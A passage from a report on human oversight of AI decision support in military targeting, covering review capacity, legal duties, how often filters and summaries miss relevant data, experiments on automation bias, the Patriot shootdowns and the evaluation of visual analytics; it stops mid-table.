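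This cap restricts the total that an institution accepts, whereas the Australian report recommended workload limits for individual reviewers. Applying such a cap to raw detections would be risky. A patent application can wait a month, but a launcher may be gone in an hour, so leaving detections in a long queue can have the same effect as discarding them. Simply raising the detector's threshold would not help either, because it shortens the queue by increasing misses.

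A cap suits proposed strikes much better, because a proposal that nobody reviews does not lead to a strike. If a proper check takes one person 30 minutes, a team of 20 can approve at most 40 strikes an hour. Meeting the hope Whitworth described, of a thousand high-quality targeting decisions an hour, would then require either 500 reviewers or a much lower standard for most decisions.

### What the rules require

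As of December 2026, international humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict, most clearly binds users of decision support. It requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC stresses that these duties fall on people, not software. It also considers that the duty to conduct legal reviews of new weapons extends to systems that influence how forces use weapons.

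The main US policy on human judgement, Directive 3000.09, covers only autonomy in weapons. A headquarters could therefore go from approving ten AI-recommended targets a day to approving hundreds without coming under the directive, as long as people still selected the targets.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a committee's approval does not make a bill law. Meanwhile, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use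 of artificial intelligence*.

Pentagon guidance on responsible AI goes further than the directive and calls for units to document harms, but when CSET published its report in April 2025, the department was still working out how to do so.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to principles such as lawfulness, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These principles cover AI in defence generally, including decision support, but they do not specify how much time a reviewer should have or how many targets one person may approve.

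The United Nations discusses decision support and autonomous weapons mostly separately. General Assembly Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, covers military AI as a whole. It supports applying existing international law and asks the secretary-general to collect views. Resolution 80/58 led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Neither resolution binds states, and Guyot and Moyes call the international discussions so far "broadly permissive".

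Work on regulating autonomous weapons has gone further. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

Voluntary agreements also tend to focus on weapons. heise's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a military AI conference, attended by more than 80 delegations, whose final report recommends that armed forces document their decisions when they use automated weapons. Documenting decisions based on AI recommendations would be at least as useful, because otherwise investigators may see only that a person approved a strike.

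### The cost of waiting

Those who favour faster decisions reply that delay also kills people. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, an extra hour of checking could lead to more deaths than a mistaken strike. CSET cites US general Colin Powell's rule that commanders should decide with between 40% and 70% of the information, because by the time they had more it was often too late. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) also lists speed among features that might bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages.

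Opponents are unlikely to slow down either. Australian defence researchers quoted by CSET expect adversaries that embrace AI to have a "dramatically reduced decision-making cycle". Allies are also trying to speed up. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tried out a system called ASGARD that is meant to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch. A force that deliberated for an hour over every target might lose its own artillery to a faster opponent.

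This reply is strong for launchers that are about to fire and much weaker for fixed targets such as warehouses. Even for moving targets, a force can use some of the time saved to check the software's results. If software cuts the search for a launcher from six hours to ten minutes, adding a 30-minute review still leaves the whole process nine times as fast. Commanders could set a minimum review time for each type of target and make an exception for immediate threats. The ICRC adds that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

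Human Rights Watch makes a related legal argument. Which precautions are feasible depends on circumstances, including the time available, but a force that chooses a faster method of attack should not be able to use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. A force that sets a goal of a thousand decisions an hour creates its own urgency, unlike one facing a launcher that is about to fire.

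The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because commanders can say the enemy's speed forced them to match it. Armed forces could require a commander to record the specific threat each time a review falls short of the minimum. Investigators could then compare that record with what the unit knew at the time.

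## Does filtering lose what matters?

A minimum review time helps people catch mistakes in what a system shows them, but not in what it discards. Armed forces have published very little about how many of the discarded items matter. The most detailed evidence on narrowing a search comes from a late-1990s study of intelligence analysts who did the filtering themselves.

### The Ariane 501 study

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded soon after lift-off, destroying the four Cluster scientific satellites. The cause was a fault in software reused from a slower rocket. Patterson and colleagues asked ten professional analysts to find out when and why the accident happened and what its immediate effects were, and then to give a short spoken briefing. The analysts had 7 to 30 years' experience, but none followed this rocket programme. They thought aloud during sessions of three to four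 hours while the researchers recorded their searches and the documents they opened.

The database held about 2,000 documents. Around 60% dealt directly with the accident, and the researchers judged nine especially informative. They left two analysts out of the results because one investigated a different satellite failure and the other would not finish without a working printer.

The remaining eight worked in much the same way. They ran a search, usually narrowed it until the list looked manageable, and then chose documents by title and date. Their final lists had 22 to 419 documents. They opened 4 to 29 of these and relied heavily on 1 to 4. Some said aloud that they ought to run a new search for something specific, but didn't. A new search would have erased their marks and screen layout.

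Four of the analysts relied on at least one of the nine best documents, and four relied on none.

| Average per analyst | Relied on some of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Topics covered accurately, out of 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Inaccurate statements in the briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

(The paper prints 11 instead of 9 for accurate topics, but its individual scores average 9.)

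Patterson and colleagues think persistence explains the difference. They checked nine other explanations, including experience and prior knowledge of the accident, and found little support for any of them. But with four people in each group, these checks could easily have missed a real effect. One analyst also didn't fit the pattern, finishing in 27 minutes without opening any of the nine best documents but still giving a briefing that the researchers scored as free of errors.

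Four analysts relied on none of the nine best documents. Two of them had searches that missed nearly all of the nine, returning none in one case and one in the other. The other two had most of the nine in their search results but opened few of them. One had seven and opened two, and the other had eight and opened none. The titles gave them little help. For example, "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a poor document, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the best.

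For those two analysts, a better ranking would have helped more than a looser filter. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, a longer report on the same study, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) suggest that software could recommend long, untranslated articles from trusted publications that appeared several months after the event. The study supports this kind of machine help, though it can also be used to argue against filtering.

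### Why the briefings contained errors

Some errors came from assumptions that are usually safe. One analyst said insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but Cluster was uninsured.

Other errors came from mistakes in the documents. Two analysts read the same wrong account of why the rocket had swivelled, and both also read a report that contradicted it. One opened the contradicting report last, while looking into a different question, and repeated the mistake. The other noticed that the account clashed with a third report and trusted that report, which was more recent and came from a better source.

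The hardest errors to avoid came from information that was correct when published. The day after the explosion, a scientist on the project said that the Cluster mission was "dead, dead, dead". A month later, there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and by April 1997 the plan was to rebuild all four. One analyst read only two reports that discussed Cluster's fate, from June and July 1996, and said in the briefing that the programme was over.

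Checking a second independent source would probably have caught the first two kinds of error, but it does not catch this kind, because two good sources from the same month can agree and both be out of date. The analyst who thought Cluster was finished made three errors in all, yet felt "very confident" because "everybody agrees". None of the analysts based their confidence on whether they had found the latest news. Even in the more thorough group, one analyst made the same mistake about Cluster in a written briefing, which the scores above do not cover.

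Search terms may have made this worse. Three analysts included "1996" in their searches, which favoured documents from that year. Between 14% and 27% of their results dated from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for four of the others. The same three made all six of the inaccurate statements. With so few people this could be a coincidence, and only some of the six statements involved old news. Still, a filter that favours documents from around the date of an event will tend to hide later corrections. Outdated intelligence can do far more harm in targeting, as it did in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

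The study has serious limits as evidence about today's filters because it covers eight people, one accident and keyword searches from the 1990s, with no AI. The researchers call their statistics suggestive. A current language model could go through all 2,000 documents and put the reports on Cluster in date order, which might well have prevented the worst errors. But a real search rarely starts with a collection in which 60% of the documents are on the subject.

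The study also had no group that worked without narrowing its material, so it cannot measure what was lost by narrowing. Its most useful finding is probably that experienced people cut their material drastically when time is short and cannot tell what they have left out. Patterson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Blair and Maron, in which legal analysts also misjudged how much their searches had missed.

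### What is public about machine detectors

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven are now more than two years old. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow.

These figures don't distinguish tanks the software ignored from tanks it labelled as something else, such as a truck. An analyst might still notice a mislabelled tank. The article also gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether a lower threshold would have found many more tanks without causing too many false alarms.

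Even if every failure was a miss, the comparison does not show that people would find more tanks overall. If soldiers had time to examine only 5% of the images, picked at random, they would find about 4 of every 100 tanks. Maven would find 60 by searching every image, or 30 in snow. The soldiers' higher accuracy matters most for images that someone would have examined anyway.

People also miss things in images they do examine. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. In Maven's early days in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Neither the false alarms nor this single success gives a miss rate.

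Detectors have very likely improved since 2024, but newer public test results are hard to find. Officials mostly talk about speed. At a 2025 conference, for example, Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut its timelines from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, explains that details of the Maven Smart System are not suitable for publication because forces are using it in operations. This is reasonable, since an enemy who knew that a detector failed in snow would move its tanks in snow. But without those details, outsiders cannot judge how much the system misses.

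Informed people therefore disagree, and there is little public data to settle the matter. In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, calls computer vision mature. She wants machines to scan images first by default, and analysts to have to justify scanning them by hand. Her evidence includes the war in Ukraine, army exercises and civilian uses such as monitoring infrastructure. This is good evidence that the technology is useful, but it doesn't show what the technology misses. She also accepts that targeting is harder than general analysis, because it may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that detectors go out of date as enemies modify and disguise their equipment.

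Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told Democracy Now! in 2026 that targeting systems chain together several algorithms, each with very low reliability and accuracy. Public data can't confirm "very low", but she is right that chaining matters, because losses add up across the steps. If a detector, a ranking cut-off and a summary each keep 90% of the relevant items, and their errors are unrelated, only about 73% get through all three.

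### What language models leave out

There is more public evidence about summaries, although the best of it comes from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 fabrications. It also cites a study in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits left out something important and 42% included something unsupported.

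Lin and colleagues built software to find such omissions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. Given a new AI summary, the software picks the 100 sentences in the notes that seem most important, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one. In a test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician.

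That figure could be too high, because one clinician's view was enough, or too low, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates for each summary. Newer models may also omit less. A more basic problem for intelligence work is that the software learned what is important from what doctors had included before. This works well for hospital stays because they resemble one another. If an agency trained the same software on old intelligence reports, it would probably notice when a summary left out a missile test, but not when it left out a bakery's bread deliveries. The records averaged about 580 sentences, so the software also sets aside more than four-fifths of each one before checking for omissions.

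*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions by changing the source. If a report mentions 12 launchers, the method changes the number to 15, leaves the summary alone and measures how the probability a language model assigns to the summary changes. That probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions 12 launchers, but barely change if it leaves the number out. This could be a good way to check whether a summary includes a fact that a commander has asked about. But someone has to choose the fact first, so the method helps less with information that nobody knew to look for.

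Readers can't easily notice such gaps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts assessed AI answers about academic papers. They worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never know the AI had ignored an important section. Subtle omissions could do as much harm as large ones because the answer still looked complete.

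Language models were not good at spotting gaps either, at least in mid-2025. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, but they improved substantially when a placeholder marked each omission. Models have advanced a lot since then, so this result may no longer hold, but placeholders are still a good idea. A summary could end with a list of the reports it did not use, so that the reader could open them.

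### Why misses are hard to count

The obvious way to look for misses is to check a random sample of what the filter rejected. If a share p of the rejected items is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the rejected items are relevant, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing none. An agency that checked 3,000 rejected items and found nothing relevant could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 0.1% were relevant, or up to 1,000 in a million. To lower that limit to about 100, it would have to check 30,000 items and find nothing relevant, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

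Whether 1,000 missed items is a lot depends on how many relevant items the filter let through. If it passed 9,000, it missed at most about 10% of all the relevant items. If it passed only 100, it could have missed more than 90%. The same clean sample would be consistent with both cases.

Checking more of the items that scored just below the threshold makes better use of reviewers' time. For example, if 20,000 of the million rejected items are close to the threshold and a sample of 2,000 contains 40 relevant ones, that group probably contains about 400. But if the agency also checks 3,000 of the other 980,000 and finds nothing, as many as 980 relevant items could remain there. Most of the uncertainty comes from the items that scored furthest below the threshold.

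Comparing two searches gives another estimate of how many items were missed. Suppose one detector finds 80 launchers, a second finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The second detector found 60% of the first one's launchers, so it may find about 60% of all launchers, which implies a total of 100. Together they found 92, so about 8 are missing. This works only if the detectors' misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss camouflaged launchers, as detectors trained on the same labels may, the number missing will be higher.

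All of these methods also depend on reviewers recognising a relevant item. A reviewer who sees the bakery report alone will mark it as irrelevant, as the filter did. Reviewers who check a sample can then conclude that the filter loses almost nothing, even if it regularly discards reports that matter only in combination.

### An audit that could answer the question

A better audit would start from events instead of items. An agency could take a month of data from a past operation, including everything the filter rejected, and list events it now knows happened, such as a launcher firing from a particular wood. Experienced analysts with no deadline would search the data for every image and report that could have warned of each event, alone or together. Engineers would then check how many of these the filter had shown to anyone, how far down the queue they were and whether any summary mentioned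 them.

This would count the bakery report, because the analysts would already know that troops had moved into the barracks. It would still leave out events that nobody discovered, so the agency would also need to sample rejected items. The agency should also test the detector on known targets, including camouflaged vehicles and vehicles in snow. These tests need far fewer images than sampling does, because every image contains a target. If a detector missed 40 of 100 known tanks, its true miss rate under those conditions would probably be between 30% and 50%.

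People miss things too, so a filter's miss rate alone would not show whether filtering was worthwhile. The agency could randomly assign analysts to two groups and give both the same month of data and the same number of hours. One group would use the filter, and the other would search and browse the full collection. If the first group identified 30 of 50 events and the second 12, the filter would be worth having despite the 20 it missed. The agency should also compare which events each group found, because a filter that found more trucks but fewer surprise attacks could still be the worse choice.

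The answer would apply only to that filter and that kind of operation, so the agency would have to repeat at least part of the audit when it changed models or thresholds. It would also have to keep the rejected data. Pierson wants satellites to filter images in orbit so that they send less to the ground. Those satellites would need to transmit a random sample of the images they reject.

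## Do people catch the machine's errors?

A fuel truck mislabelled "launcher" appears on the screen, where a person can check it, unlike a target that the filter discards. Every approach to oversight relies on people to reject at least some of these visible errors. In experiments, the share they reject varies widely. Trained sonar operators rejected about three-quarters of false cues, while inexperienced radiologists rated only one in five mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was wrong.

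### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, a person makes a judgement, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, then receives advice that may be wrong and can change the answer. With only two possible answers, there are four cases:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | Both agree, and the answer stands | Switching makes the answer wrong |
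| First answer is wrong | Switching corrects the answer | Both agree, and the mistake survives |

Someone who switches to a wrong answer on a machine's advice shows automation bias, while someone who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice may be showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when it is more reliable than the person. Both can cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

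Counting how often people change their answers does not distinguish corrections from new mistakes. If two analysts each change 10 of 100 answers, one may have corrected 10 mistakes and the other may have made 10. One of the measures in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore counts only switches to correct advice. When answers are on a scale, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely.

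### The nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five, with feedback. They then judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

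People changed 23% of their answers overall. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because newcomers distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

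These rates count good and bad switches alike, so the peak alone doesn't show that people made more mistakes. Their results for people who had done badly in practice are more informative. Those with the least AI background made the right switch only about half the time, the same as if they had followed the advice blindly, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time.

However, many participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, with no time limit, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from anyone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but people who have learned the job presumably have more reason to trust their own judgment.

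### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate the problem. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

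Even these rates understate how often people abandon a correct answer, because some participants had already chosen the wrong one. Cadets got 77% right during practice and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon roughly 11% of their correct answers and the public 35%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, a figure that is probably misleading. Taken at face value, it would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. A cadet who was right and then got the same answer from the AI would count as having rejected the advice.

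Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser had been extensively tested, although in the experiment this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take this difference as a sign of good judgement, and in real life it often would be. But a contractor's assurances might sway officers just as much as test results.

The study cannot establish whether military training explains the cadets' lead, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers, were much better at the task, and took the test three years after the public, when many more people had used chatbots.

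### Fatigue, rank, queues and consequences

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish. None of them faced a queue of several hundred detections or had to contradict a colonel who wanted a strike approved, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave them far more reason to doubt it than a good detector would.

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) describes a larger experiment that came closer to real targeting decisions. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from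 intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and the researchers found no automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It doesn't show that they catch errors, because the comparison is between sources of information, not between right and wrong recommendations. Someone who approves fewer of the strikes a machine recommends will approve fewer bad ones and fewer good ones, and may be no better at telling them apart. Press reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza also suggest that people may behave differently in war.

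In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) measured errors among 36 active-duty US personnel who had trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four searches, three with software that circled possible targets. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

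Rested operators found about 79% of the main targets both with and without the software. They accepted 27% of the false cues when rested and 23% after a night without sleep, so fatigue did not make them noticeably more likely to accept false cues. But when tired, they were more confident in their own false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. The navy uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so a tired operator's mistakes could be harder for others to spot. Smith and colleagues did not test tired operators without the software, and practice may have offset some of the effect of fatigue.

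Time pressure also seems to increase reliance somewhat. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessing pathology images moved 48% of the way towards the AI's advice when they had time and 54% when they were under pressure. This measure does not distinguish good advice from bad. Neither experiment varied the number of items waiting for review, which may matter more in a targeting cell than a deadline on each item.

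### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

People check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

An AI system can gain a good reputation quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

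| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These errors occurred in 30% of the later cases, whereas a good military system might mislabel one detection in a hundred or fewer.

In visual searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they come to expect no target, so they look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner. Training does not remove the problem, which also affects radiologists and airport screeners (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A wrong label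 among hundreds of correct ones is also a rare target, so people reviewing an AI's labels probably behave similarly, although these studies did not test label checking.

A more accurate detector can be safer overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one detector is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 detections and reviewers catch 70 of these errors, leaving 30. A better detector is wrong on only 10, but reviewers have come to expect it to be right and catch only 4, leaving 6. With the better detector, reviewers remove only 4 errors for every 1,000 checks, so a commander who treats their approval as a strong safeguard is mistaken.

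Small errors are also hard to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when a rating was off by 2 points, 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points. In targeting, a small error can be as deadly as a large one, because a location that is off by 80 metres may look almost right on a map but put the strike on the house next door.

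### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Patriot is more than decision support because it can fire automatically, but in the Tornado's case people accepted the machine's classification.

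The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on those they would meet in Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too.

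In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust the system's software. Patriot was designed to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to one being shot down. The board recommended giving operators more control.

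The Patriot crews therefore relied on the system partly because the army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that procedures for using AI can direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey of individual cadets would not detect this, because officers who are sceptical in a classroom may still follow the drill in a command post.

### Which remedies work

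Explanations have not reliably helped people catch the machine's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference, and written reasoning seems to have increased over-reliance, plausibly because a fluent argument gives people a reason to stop checking. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information closed the gap between machine and human sources. This is useful if the machine is right, but it could make people more willing to approve a bad strike.

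Warnings and confidence scores can fail too. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Smith and colleagues suggest showing sonar operators a confidence score for each cue but have not tested this. A score can help only if it tends to be lower when the machine is wrong.

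Showing people a second option doesn't seem to help much either. Xu and colleagues examined 122 questions on which a language model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

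A better interface can at least save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. They could use the time saved for more checks, but the extra confidence could lead them to check less.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is more promising in principle, because a disagreement then gives the reviewer a reason to look again. But everyone in the aircraft experiments judged first, so those results don't show whether the order mattered. Judging first also loses much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so it would suit proposed strikes, or a random sample of detections, better than a queue of thousands.

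Expertise helps fairly consistently. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, tutors did better than online participants, and cadets did better than the public. But these groups differed in many ways besides training. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The Patriot findings suggest that crews should practise on realistic false alarms, which a general course on AI may not include.

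The clearest experimental success comes from research on rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was giving people short bursts of trials with feedback, in which targets were common, between longer stretches in which targets were rare. This also produced more false alarms. An agency could try the same thing by planting errors, so that analysts see frequent mistakes for a few minutes at intervals during a shift. The agency would also need to count false alarms, which in this case would be correct detections that analysts rejected.

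### A test at realistic volumes

An armed force could test how workload affects review in an experiment that would take about one analyst's working year in total. Forty analysts would each work six eight-hour shifts, checking detections whose correct labels the researchers already knew. In three shifts they would receive one detection a minute, or 480 a shift, and in the other three one every 20 seconds, or 1,440 a shift. If the machine mislabeled 1% of the detections, the analysts together would see 576 errors at the slower pace and 1,728 at the faster one. That should be enough to detect a fall in the share they caught from 60% to 50%, unless the faster pace affected some analysts much more than others.

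A second group could do the same work with 10% of the labels wrong, to show how much the rarity of errors matters. Within each group, half the analysts, picked at random, would judge each image before seeing the label. The researchers would also have to count correct detections that analysts rejected, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Comparing the results with the detector's own accuracy, and with analysts who worked without it, would show whether analysts and the detector did better together than either did alone.

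Running the test during a military exercise would add some of the missing pressure. Some shifts could start at midnight, a commander could press for more targets, and each mistaken strike could use up missiles the unit would need later. Some of the images should also contain launchers the detector has not marked, to test whether analysts still search the images themselves.

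## Do visual displays improve judgement?

Supporters of visual analytics hope that good displays will help people notice wrong labels on the screen and important data that no filter flagged. People may like a display, or work faster with it, without noticing either kind of error. A useful test therefore has to measure what people find and what they conclude.

Woods and colleagues' criteria for tools are a good starting point for testing whether a display improves judgement. In the barracks example, a researcher could record whether analysts widened their search beyond reports of vehicles, whether they noticed the bread deliveries, and whether they changed their minds when they read in a late report that the newcomers were a construction crew.

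The researcher also needs to know the right answer and to give a comparison group the same data and time. Ideally, there is more data than anyone can read. If people can read every report, the test may show that a display helps them connect what they have read, but not that it leads them to reports they would otherwise have missed.

### Scoring the work behind the answer

Analysts can be right by luck, so it helps to score how they worked as well as what they concluded. Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007), in *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, asked nine professional intelligence analysts to play the supervisor of two junior colleagues who had each written a report on liquefied natural gas. The researchers had invented both reports, along with records of how the juniors produced them, so that one analysis would be thorough and the other shallow.

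The supervisors read the reports first, and then the records of searches, key documents, hypotheses and notes. Five of the nine changed their minds about which analysis was more rigorous. Three of them stopped preferring the shallow analysis, and the other two came to prefer it. At the end, only one supervisor thought the shallow report was ready for a decision-maker, and none thought the other report was.

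Zelik and colleagues concluded that professionals do not judge rigour by whether someone followed a set procedure. They ask whether the work is sufficient for the decision, and the study identified eight things they consider:

| Attribute | What it covers | "Thorough" analysis | "Shallow" analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis exploration | How many explanations the analyst considered | Low | Low |
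| Information search | How far the search went beyond routine sources | High | Moderate |
| Information validation | How well the analyst checked sources against one another | Moderate | Moderate |
| Stance analysis | Whether the analyst allowed for each source's viewpoint | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitivity analysis | Whether the conclusion would survive if a source proved wrong | Moderate | Moderate |
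| Specialist collaboration | How much the analyst drew on experts | Moderate | Low |
| Information synthesis | How far the analyst combined the data instead of listing them | Moderate | High |
| Explanation critique | How closely colleagues examined the reasoning | Moderate | Low |

These ratings help explain why the supervisors disagreed. The "shallow" analysis was better at combining the data, and neither analysis considered many hypotheses. The supervisors also interpreted the same evidence differently. Some saw collaboration as a strength, while others thought it meant that the junior analyst did not know the subject.

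It is less clear how much rigour improves analysts' accuracy. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored 105 forecasts from a training course for analysts in the Dutch armed forces for rigour, using a US government scale instead of the eight attributes. The more rigorous reports were more often right about whether an event would happen, but rigour was only weakly related to the accuracy of the probabilities they gave. Reports that gave 50–50 forecasts were noticeably less rigorous.

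Manger and van der Weide scored the written reports, but the nine supervisors' changes of mind suggest that a report can be a poor guide to the work behind it. A trial of a display should therefore score both the answer and the process. Software that logs searches and hypotheses would make the process easier to score.

### The Jigsaw experiment

In *Evaluating Visual Analytics Systems for Investigative Analysis*, Kang, Görg and Stasko (2009) gave 16 graduate students 90 minutes to find a fictional terrorist plot in 50 short intelligence reports, 23 of which contained clues. Four students worked on paper, four used ordinary desktop search, four had only Jigsaw's document viewer, which highlights names, and four had the full Jigsaw system, which shows how names and documents are connected.

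Two outside raters marked each student's written account and list of key people, places and events. Students lost a point for every wrong item on the list.

| Method | Average score out of 100 | Individual scores | Reports each person opened, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
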